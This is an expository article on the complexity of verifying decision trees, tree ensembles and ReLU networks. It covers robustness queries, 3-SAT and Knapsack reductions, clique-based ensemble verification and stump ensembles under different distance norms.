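# Complexity limits on verifying the behaviour of decision trees, tree ensembles, neural networks and programs

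## What a verifier is asked, and how difficulty is measured

Verifying a machine-learning model means establishing that it meets a stated condition on every input in a stated set. The set is usually infinite or too large to list, so a verifier has to work from the model's structure, such as the splits of a decision tree, the weights of a neural network or the instructions of a program. The difficulty depends on the kind of model. A single decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of threshold tests, can be verified in time proportional to its size. Verification is NP-hard for tree ensembles (models that add up or take a vote over the outputs of many trees) and for ReLU networks (neural networks whose units output the larger of zero and a weighted sum). NP-hard roughly means that no known method is fast in every case and few people expect one to be found. For arbitrary programs,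 no general method exists. These differences matter for a proposal in AI safety to build safety-critical systems only from models that people can follow and computers can check.

Not everything we want from a model can be written as such a condition. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) give the example of an animal classifier. It is extremely hard to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could would probably not need the network. Other requirements can be stated exactly, for example that a small change to an image should not change its label, or that a loan decision should not depend on the applicant's gender.

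### The query

A verification query consists of a model $f$, a set $X$ of inputs and a condition on the output. The question is whether $f(x)$ meets the condition for every $x$ in $X$. Most often $X$ is a box around some point $c$, containing every input whose coordinates each lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of those of $c$. Robustness is the query whose condition is "the same decision as at $c$":

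$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } |x_i - c_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i:\quad \text{class}(f(x)) = \text{class}(f(c)).$$

This statement is false exactly when some $x$ in the box, called a counterexample, gets a different class. The model is therefore robust at $c$ exactly when the box contains no counterexample. A procedure that decides whether the model is robust also decides whether a counterexample exists, and vice versa, with yes and no swapped.

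A network from Bollig's notes is small enough to check by hand. It has three ReLU units and computes the larger of two numbers:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - \text{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

Suppose an alarm goes off whenever the output exceeds 2.5. At the point (3, 2) the output is 3 and the alarm sounds. For $\varepsilon = 0.4$ that decision is robust, because $x_1$ never drops below 2.6 in the box. For $\varepsilon = 0.6$ it is not robust, because the box contains the point (2.4, 2), where the output is 2.4.

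### Testing, exact verifiers and incomplete verifiers

Testing means running the model on some of the inputs in $X$. A test can find a counterexample, but passing tests don't show how the model behaves on untested inputs. Bollig gives a second network of the same shape with less tidy weights, whose outputs are 3.049 at (3, 2), 9.026 at (4, 9) and 92.79 at (4, 93). Each output is within about 0.2 of the larger input, which suggests that the network approximates the larger input in general. At (−5, −3), however, all three units output zero and the network returns its constant term, 0.07, where the larger input is −3. This failure covers a whole region of the plane, so a few more tests would have caught it, but a failure in a thin sliver of a space with thousands of dimensions is much easier to miss.

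A verifier is sound if it never labels an unsafe model safe, and complete if it always reaches the right verdict. An exact verifier has both properties. An incomplete verifier is sound but may return "unknown", usually in exchange for speed.

The simplest incomplete method passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers. In the alarm example with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, $x_1$ lies between 2.6 and 3.4 and $x_2$ between 1.6 and 2.4. The first unit then outputs between 0.2 and 1.8, the second between 1.6 and 2.4, and the third zero. The lower bounds add up to 1.8, which is below the threshold of 2.5, so the method answers "unknown" although the decision is robust. It loses precision because it treats $x_2$ in the first unit and $x_2$ in the second as if they could vary independently. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the lower bounds add up to 2.7, and the method proves robustness.

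An exact verifier can instead split the problem into cases. Each ReLU unit either passes on its weighted sum or outputs zero, and for any fixed choice of which units do which (the activation pattern), the whole network is a linear function. In the box with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, only one pattern occurs, so the network reduces to $f = x_1$, whose minimum is 2.6. In general, a network with $k$ units has up to $2^k$ patterns, which for 300 units is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

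### Why the same problem is both NP-complete and coNP-complete

Complexity theorists count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, which means it takes at most about $n^k$ steps on an input of size $n$, for some fixed $k$. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. Checking a single decision tree is in P. Wurm (2026) notes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that checking a network is also in P if every unit outputs its weighted sum unchanged.

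NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Does this box contain a counterexample?" is such a problem, since anyone given a counterexample can check it by running the model once. With real-valued inputs, however, a counterexample might need infinitely many digits. The standard certificate for ReLU networks, which Wurm describes, avoids this by specifying the activation pattern and the constraint that fails. Once those are fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that known algorithms solve in polynomial time.

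coNP is the mirror image, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short certificate. "Is the model robust on this box?" belongs here, with the counterexample as the certificate for "no". A "yes" is a claim about every point of the box, and there may be no brief way to prove it. In particular cases there is one: the interval calculation for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is a complete proof in three lines. But if every robust ReLU network had a short, quickly checkable proof of its robustness, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists do not believe.

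A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Papers describe ReLU verification as NP-complete when the question is whether some input leads to a bad output, and as coNP-complete when the question is whether all inputs lead to good ones, as in Wurm's paper. These descriptions are consistent because the two questions have opposite yes-or-no answers.

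### 3-SAT and what a reduction proves

Proofs of such hardness usually start from 3-SAT. An instance is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables by "or", as in

$$(a \lor b \lor \lnot c) \land (\lnot a \lor c \lor d).$$

The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Here, setting $a$ and $c$ to true satisfies them all. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ assignments, and nobody has found an algorithm that always answers the question in polynomial time.

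A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. Wurm gives one from 3-SAT to ReLU networks. It converts a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, in linear time, into a network with $n$ inputs and $4n + 2m + 1$ further nodes. When the input is an assignment written as zeros and ones, the output is the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies. The output at any real-valued point is no higher than at the zero-one point to which it rounds. The claim that the output is at most $m-1$ on every input therefore has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with 1,201 nodes beyond its inputs, which is tiny by current standards. An exact verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also decide the formula quickly.

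It would also settle many other questions, because tens of thousands of problems reduce to one another in this way, and either all of them have a fast algorithm or none does. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, lists a few of these problems, including colouring maps and finding large groups of mutual friends in a social network.

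Translating 3-SAT into verification shows that verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT. Engineers routinely translate in the other direction, turning verification into a logical formula so that they can use existing solvers, but this shows only that verification is no harder than solving such formulas.

### Questions harder than robustness

Some questions about a model combine "there exists" with "for every". A backdoor, for example, is a trigger pattern that forces an output chosen by the attacker, whatever input it is added to. Checking for one means asking whether *there exists* a trigger that produces the attacker's output *for every* input it is added to. Even when a candidate trigger is given, confirming that it works on every input is a coNP question. Problems of this form make up $\Sigma_2^P$, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, in which each further alternation between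 "exists" and "for every" moves up one level. Wurm proves that finding such triggers in ReLU networks is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete if the trigger's values come from a finite list. A polynomial number of robustness checks therefore cannot determine whether a trigger exists, unless the hierarchy collapses.

The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the problems of counting how many certificates an instance of an NP problem has. In verification, the counting problem is to find how many of the $2^n$ zero-one inputs make the property fail. For the network built from a 3-SAT formula, that number equals the number of satisfying assignments, so counting failures is at least as hard as counting the formula's solutions. Such counting is hard because the entire polynomial hierarchy reduces to #P, a theorem of Toda's that Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

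PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Wurm cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification is in PSPACE if the network computes in fixed-width arithmetic, as real hardware does, and the specification is about the resulting strings of bits.

NEXP allows exponentially long certificates and exponential time to check them. For example, a verifier might have to decide whether any text of up to $N$ symbols makes a model produce a forbidden output. Writing $N$ takes only a few digits, but the offending text may be $N$ symbols long, so the counterexample can be exponentially longer than the question.

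Undecidable problems are harder than all of these, because no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time. Questions about the behaviour of arbitrary programs are undecidable. For ReLU networks, however, Bollig shows that every property that can be written in linear arithmetic with "exists" and "for every" is decidable.

### How to read a hardness result

A theorem that verification is coNP-complete is about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, it rules out an exact verifier that is fast on every network, but it does not determine how verifiers perform on the networks people train. Fortnow makes the same point about logic, where P ≠ NP could be true even if solvers work well on the formulas anyone cares about. Wurm describes a result by Soltanalian that even after small random noise is added to every weight and bias, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time, unless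 randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. Hard networks are therefore not isolated points. But an adversary still picks the network to which the noise is added, so the result does not show whether training produces hard or easy networks.

Running time is also measured relative to the size of the model as written down. For example, a model can be written as a table that lists the output for each of the $2^n$ zero-one inputs. Checking it takes one pass down the table, which is linear time, but for $n = 100$ the table is too large to store. A linear-time check is therefore practical only if the model is of reasonable size.

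Most of these results are conditional. Problems complete for NP, coNP, $\Sigma_2^P$ or PSPACE lie outside P if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. NEXP-complete and undecidable problems are proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, still described P versus NP as open on 3 December 2026. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released AI-generated proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It is unclear whether those proofs bring P versus NP any closer to being resolved. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof "by man or machine" in his lifetime.

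The usual grounds for believing it are informal. Bill Gasarch gives two in the Computational Complexity blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The first is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for satisfiability and failed. The second is that such an algorithm would put all of NP in P. He finds the second more convincing. The refutation of a stronger conjecture supports his view, because the first reason applied equally well to that conjecture.

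That conjecture is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), on which many finer lower bounds rest. According to ETH there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on formulas with $n$ variables. In late October 2026 OpenAI refuted it, and Anthropic did so independently, in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both proofs have versions checked by the proof assistant Lean. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports a further, 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes time

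$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\, 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

in which the exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$. That is still far from polynomial, so P ≠ NP and every completeness result above are unaffected. What has gone is the support for any theorem of the form "assuming ETH, no algorithm runs faster than this". Such a bound may yet be true, but it now needs another argument.

The new algorithm also does not speed up NP problems in general. Fortnow points out that it does not help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. It would not help with a verification query that grows as much in translation either. Even for 3-SAT, the gain is purely theoretical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the paper's parameters that OpenAI's algorithm does nothing more sophisticated than exhaustive search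 unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

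## Decision trees and tree ensembles

Verifying a single decision tree involves none of these difficulties. Each test in the tree compares one feature (one coordinate of the input) with a threshold, and the last test leads to a leaf, which holds the output. A tree with $n$ leaves therefore has at most $n$ different outputs, however many inputs there are, and a verifier can check the leaves one at a time. People often combine many trees into an ensemble because ensembles are usually more accurate than a single tree. Random forests take a vote or an average over their trees' outputs, and boosted trees add the outputs up.

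### Checking one tree

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, check a single tree by working out which inputs reach each leaf. They start at the root with the whole input space. A test of the form $x_t \le \eta$ divides the current set in two, with the inputs that pass going left and the rest going right. Only the range of feature $t$ changes, so the inputs that reach leaf $i$ always form a box,

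$$B^i = (l^i_1, r^i_1] \times \dots \times (l^i_d, r^i_d],$$

where $d$ is the number of features and some of the ends may be infinite. To get from a point $x$ into this box, each feature has to move by a certain gap. The gap is zero if the feature is already in range, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearer end. In a robustness query every feature may move by up to $\varepsilon$, so only the largest gap matters. The distance from $x$ to the nearest counterexample is

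$$r^*(x) = \min_{i:\, v_i \ne y}\ \max_{t}\ \text{gap}_t(x, B^i),$$

where $v_i$ is the class at leaf $i$ and $y$ is the class of $x$. The tree is robust at $x$ for every $\varepsilon$ below $r^*(x)$.

A tree with two features might first test whether $x_1 \le 5$. Inputs that pass go on to the test $x_2 \le 9$, and the others go on to $x_2 \le 2$. The point (3, 5) passes $x_1 \le 5$ and $x_2 \le 9$ and reaches leaf A, where the tree rejects it.

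| Leaf | Inputs that reach it | Class | Gaps from (3, 5) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1 \le 5,\ x_2 \le 9$ | reject | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| B | $x_1 \le 5,\ x_2 > 9$ | accept | 0 and 4 | 4 |
| C | $x_1 > 5,\ x_2 \le 2$ | accept | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| D | $x_1 > 5,\ x_2 > 2$ | reject | 2 and 0 | 2 |

Leaf D is the closest of the other leaves, but it has the same class as A, so reaching it doesn't change the decision. Of the two accepting leaves, C is closer, so $r^* = 3$. There is a counterexample at (5.5, 2) for $\varepsilon = 3$, but the decision is robust for $\varepsilon = 2.9$. The table proves this because its four rows cover every possible input.

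Writing down $n$ boxes with $d$ intervals each takes time $O(nd)$. Chen and colleagues also give an $O(n)$ version that traverses the tree depth-first and keeps only one box and one running distance. Each test changes one interval. If the traversal crosses to the side of the threshold where $x$ does not lie, the running distance rises to $|x_t - \eta|$, unless it is already larger. On the way back up, the algorithm restores the old values. The paper's pseudocode mistakenly sets the initial best distance to zero instead of infinity, which would make the answer always zero.

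The method is fast because the boxes cover the whole space without overlapping, and there are no more boxes than leaves. A ReLU network, by contrast, can have exponentially more linear regions than units. The method also works for properties other than robustness. Given any box of inputs, which may fix some features and leave others free, the verifier checks whether that box overlaps the box of a leaf with a forbidden output. It can also compute what share of the inputs fail, because the volumes of disjoint boxes add up.

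### Why adding trees makes the problem hard

An ensemble of $K$ trees computes

$$f(x) = T_1(x) + \dots + T_K(x)$$

and picks a class according to whether the sum exceeds a threshold. Each tree divides the space in its own way, and leaves of different trees do overlap. The sum is constant only where all $K$ trees stay at the same leaf. With 100 trees of 8 leaves each, there are $8^{100} = 2^{300}$ ways to choose one leaf per tree, which is also the number of activation patterns in a network with 300 ReLU units. Many of these combinations are contradictory, because one leaf requires $x_1 \le 5$ and another $x_1 > 6$, for example. The difficulty lies in finding out which combinations are possible and what they add up to.

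A reduction from 3-SAT shows that this is hard in general. The ensemble has one feature per variable, and $x_i > 0.5$ means "true". Each clause becomes a small tree. For the clause $(a \lor b \lor \lnot c)$, the tree tests $a$ and outputs 1 if $a$ is true. Otherwise, it tests $b$ and outputs 1 if $b$ is true. If $b$ is also false, it tests $c$ and outputs 1 if $c$ is false and 0 if $c$ is true. Only one of the four leaves outputs 0, and an input reaches that leaf exactly when it makes the clause false. The sum over all $m$ trees is therefore the number of clauses that the input satisfies, so some input gives a sum of $m$ exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

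Every real-valued input represents an assignment here, so the proof doesn't need the rounding argument in Wurm's reduction to ReLU networks. The construction also gives a robustness query. The point (0.5, …, 0.5) represents the assignment with all variables false, and with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the box around it contains every assignment. If the all-false assignment doesn't satisfy the formula, the decision "some clause fails" is robust at this point exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes 400 trees with 1,200 tests in total. Chen and colleagues verified trained ensembles of up to 1,000 trees, so 400 trees is not an unusual size.

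The first published proof, in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016), uses the same trees but puts $-m$ at the leaf where the clause is false and 1 at the other leaves. If an input satisfies all the clauses, the sum is $m$. If it violates at least one, the sum is at most $(m-1) - m = -1$, so the usual classification threshold of zero separates the two cases. The zero-one version needs a threshold of $m - \tfrac12$, though subtracting $(m-\tfrac12)/m$ from every leaf moves that threshold to zero as well.

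The zero-one version still distinguishes an input that violates one clause from an input that violates many, which helps prove hardness for shallower trees. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) states that verification is NP-complete as soon as an ensemble contains several trees of depth 2. A tree of depth 2 can check a clause with two variables, and the sum of the trees' outputs again counts the satisfied clauses. Deciding whether an assignment can satisfy at least $k$ such clauses is NP-complete, although deciding whether one can satisfy *all* of them takes only polynomial time. So it is also NP-complete to decide whether the ensemble's output can reach $k$.

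The problem remains hard when the trees vote instead of having their outputs added. If $m-1$ trees that always vote "no" are added to the $m$ clause trees, a majority for "yes" requires every clause tree to vote "yes". *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) proves hardness for majority votes even when the size of each tree is bounded by a constant, and Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, extend this to weighted votes. They conclude that the difficulty comes from combining the trees, not from the size of any one tree. This matters for the idea of building safe systems from readable parts, because a person can follow each of 400 trees with three yes-or-no tests and still not know what their sum can do.

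### Overlapping leaves as a graph

Chen and colleagues restate the ensemble problem as a graph problem, which shows more precisely when it is hard. They discard every leaf whose box does not overlap the query box. Each remaining leaf becomes a vertex, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair is joined by an edge. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so a clique of $K$ vertices contains exactly one leaf from each tree. The ensemble has a counterexample exactly when the leaf values of some $K$-clique sum to a value on the wrong side of the threshold.

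For the formula $(a \lor b \lor \lnot c) \land (\lnot a \lor c \lor d)$, for instance, the first tree has a leaf for "$a$ true" and the second has one for "$a$ true, $c$ true". Their boxes overlap and both leaves hold a 1, so they form a clique with the value 2, which corresponds to a satisfying assignment. The first tree's leaf for "$a$ false, $b$ true" has no edge to that leaf of the second tree, because $a$ can't be both true and false.

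The restatement is correct only if boxes that overlap in pairs also share a common point. This is true of boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes, but not of all shapes. For example, three thin strips can cross each other in a triangle without any point lying in all three. To see why it holds for the boxes, consider their intervals for a single feature, and let $L$ be the largest left end. Every other interval starts at or before $L$ and ends after it, because it overlaps the interval that starts at $L$. The points just to the right of $L$ therefore lie in all the intervals. Choosing such a value for each feature gives a point in all the boxes. The query set is also a box, so including it in the argument gives a common point inside it.

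From this, Chen and colleagues derive a bound on the time needed for exact verification of $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features:

$$\min\{O(n^K),\ O((2Kn)^d)\}.$$

The expression $n^K$ counts the ways to choose one leaf per tree. The expression $(2Kn)^d$ comes from bounding the number of regions in which $K$ leaves overlap. Each such region is a box, and each coordinate of its lower corner is the lower end of one of the leaves' intervals. For each feature there are at most $Kn$ leaves to choose from, so there are at most $(Kn)^d$ regions. The general theorem about graphs of boxes that the paper cites has an extra factor of 2 inside the bracket.

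Exact verification therefore takes polynomial time if either the number of trees or the number of features is fixed. For 100 trees with 8 leaves each and only two features, the bound is about 2.6 million steps, compared with $8^{100}$. But the number of features has to be very small for this bound to be practical. One ensemble that Chen and colleagues tested, trained on particle-physics data, has 300 trees of depth 8 and 28 features. With up to 256 leaves per tree, the smaller of the two bounds is about $10^{145}$ steps.

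The number of trees matters more than their size. With 3,000 leaves in total, three trees of 1,000 leaves each allow $10^9$ combinations of leaves, while 300 trees of 10 leaves each allow $10^{300}$. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend fewer, deeper trees to anyone who wants to analyse the model afterwards. They also show that this advice is specific to trees, since the same questions are already intractable for an ensemble of two linear models.

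It would be better still to keep $K$ out of the exponent of $n$. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in $K$ if it can be solved in time $g(K)$ times a polynomial in the size of the model, where $g$ may grow quickly but the polynomial's exponent does not depend on $K$. Bassan and colleagues show that this is unlikely for box queries that fix some features and leave the rest free. These queries are coW[1]-complete with $K$ as the parameter, which makes them as hard as deciding whether a graph contains no clique of $K$ vertices, a problem that most complexity theorists believe is not fixed-parameter tractable. If each tree has at most, say, 8 leaves, however, going through all $8^K$ combinations of leaves is a fixed-parameter algorithm, though it is practical only for small $K$.

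Algorithms from computational geometry reduce the dependence on the number of features. Each leaf is a box with a weight, and the ensemble's largest output is the largest total weight of the boxes that cover any one point. Geometers call finding this maximum the weighted depth problem. *Combinatorial Designs Meet Hypercliques* (Gorbachev and Künnemann, 2023) reviews algorithms that solve it in time about $N^{d/2}$ for $N$ boxes, though it doesn't discuss trees. With $N = Kn$, this roughly halves the exponent in the bound of Chen and colleagues.

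Lower bounds also carry over, since a tree with $2d$ tests can output 1 inside a given box and 0 outside it. One such bound rules out algorithms that run in time $N^{o(d)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $d$. That result assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it lost its support in October 2026. Gorbachev and Künnemann's own bounds rest on a different conjecture, about finding cliques in hypergraphs. If it holds, four features require about $N^{1.905}$ time, close to the $N^2$ of the best algorithms.

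### Exact search and quicker bounds

Kantchelian and colleagues verify ensembles exactly by translating them into a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each distinct test gets a variable that is 0 or 1, and each leaf gets a variable that equals 1 if the input reaches it. The constraints keep the tests consistent (if $x_1 < 3$ holds, so does $x_1 < 5$), select exactly one leaf per tree, and make that leaf agree with the tests on its path. Another constraint puts the sum of the selected leaf values on the wrong side of the threshold. A general-purpose solver then finds the closest input that meets all the constraints, which gives the exact distance to the nearest counterexample but can take exponential time. On a handwritten digit recognition task, they found that tree ensembles had competitive accuracy but were the most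 fragile of the models compared, which included logistic regression and a small neural network.

A much faster approach finds the worst leaf value that inputs in the query box can reach in each tree separately, then adds up these values. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses this bound during training because computing it takes only one pass over the leaves. The bound is sound but incomplete. Suppose one tree outputs 1 if $x_1 > 5$ and 0 otherwise, and another outputs 1 if $x_1 \le 5$ and 0 otherwise. Their sum is always 1, but if the query box includes values on both sides of the threshold, the bound is 2, even though no single input reaches both leaves with value 1. Interval arithmetic loses precision on ReLU networks in the same way.

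The graph allows a range of methods between these two extremes. Chen and colleagues divide the trees into small groups and list all the cliques within each group. The leaves in a clique overlap in a box, so each group becomes one larger tree whose leaves are those boxes. Adding up the worst leaves of the merged trees gives a tighter bound than before, because it accounts for all the overlaps inside each group. Merging these trees again tightens the bound further, and it becomes exact once a single tree remains. The bound is sound at every level, so the user can stop at any of them.

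In 2019, Chen and colleagues tested an ensemble of 200 trees, trained to be robust, on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They let every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon = 0.2$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and verified that the ensemble classified 78% of the test images correctly under every such change. Verification took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for integer programming.

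However, integer programming found the exact distance to the nearest counterexample, while the graph method found only a lower bound on it. The exact distance averaged 0.264 over the 50 images on which the team ran integer programming, and the lower bound averaged 0.253 over 500 images. The bound was looser on other data. For the conventionally trained version of the 300-tree physics ensemble, the graph method cut the time from 68 minutes to 1.3 seconds, but its bound was only 79% of the true distance.

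Later verifiers search the same graph more selectively. Veritas, introduced in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), builds a clique one tree at a time. To find the largest output, it scores each partial clique by adding the leaf values chosen so far to the best value still reachable in each remaining tree, and extends the highest-scoring one first. The score never underestimates the output a partial clique can lead to, so as soon as a complete clique has the highest score among the candidates, it is optimal. If time runs out first, Veritas still returns an upper and a lower bound on the largest output.

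Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, searched for counterexamples around 10,000 MNIST images in an ensemble of 50 trees with two classes. Integer programming took 23.9 minutes in total (about 0.14 seconds per image), and an approximate version of Veritas took 47.9 seconds (about 0.005 seconds per image), though the model was smaller and simpler than the one from 2019. On another dataset, with 51 features, integer programming hit the six-hour limit. But *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) measured verification times that grow exponentially, or as a large polynomial, with both the depth and the number of trees. Some researchers instead train ensembles that can be checked in polynomial time, but Cascioli and colleagues note that these have so far been considerably less accurate.

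When there are more than two classes, Chen and colleagues compare the original class with each of the others in turn, by subtracting the trees for one class from the trees for the other and checking the sign of the result. This is exact for robustness, because the decision changes only if at least one other class scores higher than the original. It is not exact when an attacker wants to force a particular class, because that class has to outscore all the others on the same input.

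*Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) gives an example with three trees in which class 0 scores higher than class 1 on some inputs and higher than class 2 on others, but never higher than both on the same input. Each pairwise check therefore finds a solution, even though no input belongs to class 0. On six real datasets, pairwise checks left between 7% and 30% of such questions undecided for boosted trees. Devos and colleagues therefore extended Veritas to consider all classes together, which made it considerably slower on boosted trees.

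### Stumps and the choice of distance

A stump is a tree with a single test and two leaves. Sums of stumps are simple, but people use them, and Andriushchenko and Hein mention early successes in face detection. Such a sum can have exponentially many regions, since inputs can reach all $2^T$ combinations of leaves when $T$ stumps test $T$ different features. Andriushchenko and Hein nevertheless verify its robustness exactly in $O(T \log T)$ time.

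They can do this because each stump looks at only one feature. Grouping the stumps by feature turns the sum into

$$F(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_d(x_d),$$

in which each $g_j$ is a step function of a single number. In a robustness query, each feature may move by up to $\varepsilon$ regardless of what the others do. To find the lowest output in the box, a verifier can therefore minimise each $g_j$ separately and add up the results. It sorts the thresholds, which takes time $O(T \log T)$, and moves along each feature from step to step while keeping a running total.

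The argument depends on how the query measures distance. So far, the size of a change $\delta$ has been the largest change in any one feature, which mathematicians call the maximum norm or $L_\infty$. The other $L_p$ norms combine the changes into one number,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_j |\delta_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For $p = 1$ this is the total change, and for $p = 2$ it is the straight-line distance. By convention, $L_0$ is the number of features that change. A limit on $\|\delta\|_1$ or $\|\delta\|_2$ applies to all features together, so changing one feature more means the others can change less.

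Wang and colleagues prove that this makes verifying stumps NP-complete for every $p$ strictly between 0 and infinity. Their reduction starts from Knapsack, the problem of deciding whether some selection from $T$ items with weights $w_i$ and values $v_i$ has a total weight of at most $C$ and a total value of at least $D$. Each item becomes a stump on its own feature. The stump outputs $D/T$ at first, and $D/T - v_i$ once its feature has risen by $w_i^{1/p}$. With $\varepsilon = C^{1/p}$, flipping stump $i$ uses $w_i$ of a budget of $C$ and lowers the sum by $v_i$. The sum starts at $D$, so an attacker can bring it to zero or below exactly when the Knapsack problem has a solution.

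For example, take three items with weights 5, 4 and 3, values 7, 5 and 4, a capacity of 7 and a target of 9. For $p = 1$, the sum of the three stumps starts at 9 and the features may rise by 7 in total. Flipping the first stump gives the largest drop, both overall and per unit of budget, but leaves a budget of 2, which is too little to flip either of the others, so the sum stays at 2. Flipping the second and third stumps uses the whole budget and brings the sum to 0. With many stumps, no known method always finds the right selection in polynomial time. Under the maximum norm, no selection is needed because each feature has its own limit. If each feature may rise by 4, the second and third stumps flip, the first does not, and the sum is 0.

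This also explains why $L_0$ is easy, even though it limits the features jointly. Every changed feature counts equally toward the limit, however far it moves, and a Knapsack problem in which all items weigh the same is trivial. The verifier computes how much each feature could lower the output on its own, sorts these numbers and takes the largest. Wang and colleagues give the running time as $O(T + d \log d)$.

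| Model | Maximum norm ($L_\infty$) | Number of changed features ($L_0$) | $L_p$ with $0 < p < \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | linear | linear | linear |
| Sum of $T$ stumps | $O(T \log T)$ | $O(T + d\log d)$ | NP-complete |
| Sum of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

For a single tree, the choice of norm affects the answer but not the difficulty of finding it, because the gaps to each leaf stay the same and only the way of combining them changes. In the four-leaf example, C is the nearest accepting leaf under the maximum norm, at distance 3. Under $L_1$, C is at distance $2 + 3 = 5$, and B is nearer, at distance 4.

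The difficulty of each case in the table depends on whether the model or the query links the features. In a tree of depth 2, the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Stumps and a box of allowed inputs both treat each feature separately, so verifying stumps over a box is easy. An $L_1$ or $L_2$ budget links the features even when the model treats them separately.

Budgets of this kind also affect the graph method for deeper trees, because cliques can include combinations of leaves that the attacker can't reach. Suppose the total change from the origin may be at most 1, and one tree has a leaf for $x_1 > 0.6$ and another has one for $x_2 > 0.6$. The two leaves overlap and the attacker can reach either one, but reaching both at once would take a total change of more than 1.2. Wang and colleagues solve this by computing the distance from $x$ to each clique's common box, which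 takes $O(d)$ time per clique. Exact verification therefore remains polynomial for a fixed number of trees or features.

Verifying stump ensembles is also relatively easy for an NP-complete problem. Knapsack is difficult only if the weights need many digits, and a well-known method solves it quickly after rounding. Wang and colleagues adapt that method by dividing the budget into small steps and rounding in the safe direction, which makes the verifier fast but incomplete. For an ensemble of 20 stumps trained to distinguish the digits 2 and 6, it failed to verify 9.69% of the test images under $L_1$. An exact solver found that the true figure was 9.64%, but took about 80 times as long.

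The maximum norm is convenient for verification, but a model that is robust under one norm may not be robust under another. Wang and colleagues trained their stumps to withstand small changes to all features at once, and then allowed an arbitrary change to a single feature. For the digits 2 and 6, the model misclassified, or could be made to misclassify by such a change, 26% of test images. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, the figure was 100%.

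## Why checking a ReLU network is as hard as satisfiability

A few ReLU units can test whether an input satisfies one clause, as each clause tree does in the reduction for tree ensembles. The output layer adds up the results, so a fast exact verifier for ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Conversely, a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would find counterexamples in ReLU networks quickly, because the search for them is in NP.

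### Guessing which units are active

Suppose a ReLU unit has the weighted sum $s$ and the output $y$. The equation $y = \max(0, s)$ is not linear, but it holds exactly when one of two sets of linear constraints holds:

$$\text{active: } s \ge 0,\ y = s \qquad\qquad \text{inactive: } s \le 0,\ y = 0.$$

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) proves membership in NP using the fact that each ReLU unit satisfies one of two sets of linear constraints, depending on whether it is active. The certificate is the activation pattern, which has one bit per unit to select the set that applies. Together with the query box and the forbidden output, the selected constraints form a linear program, and any solution is a counterexample. Conversely, the activation pattern of any counterexample gives a linear program that has a solution.

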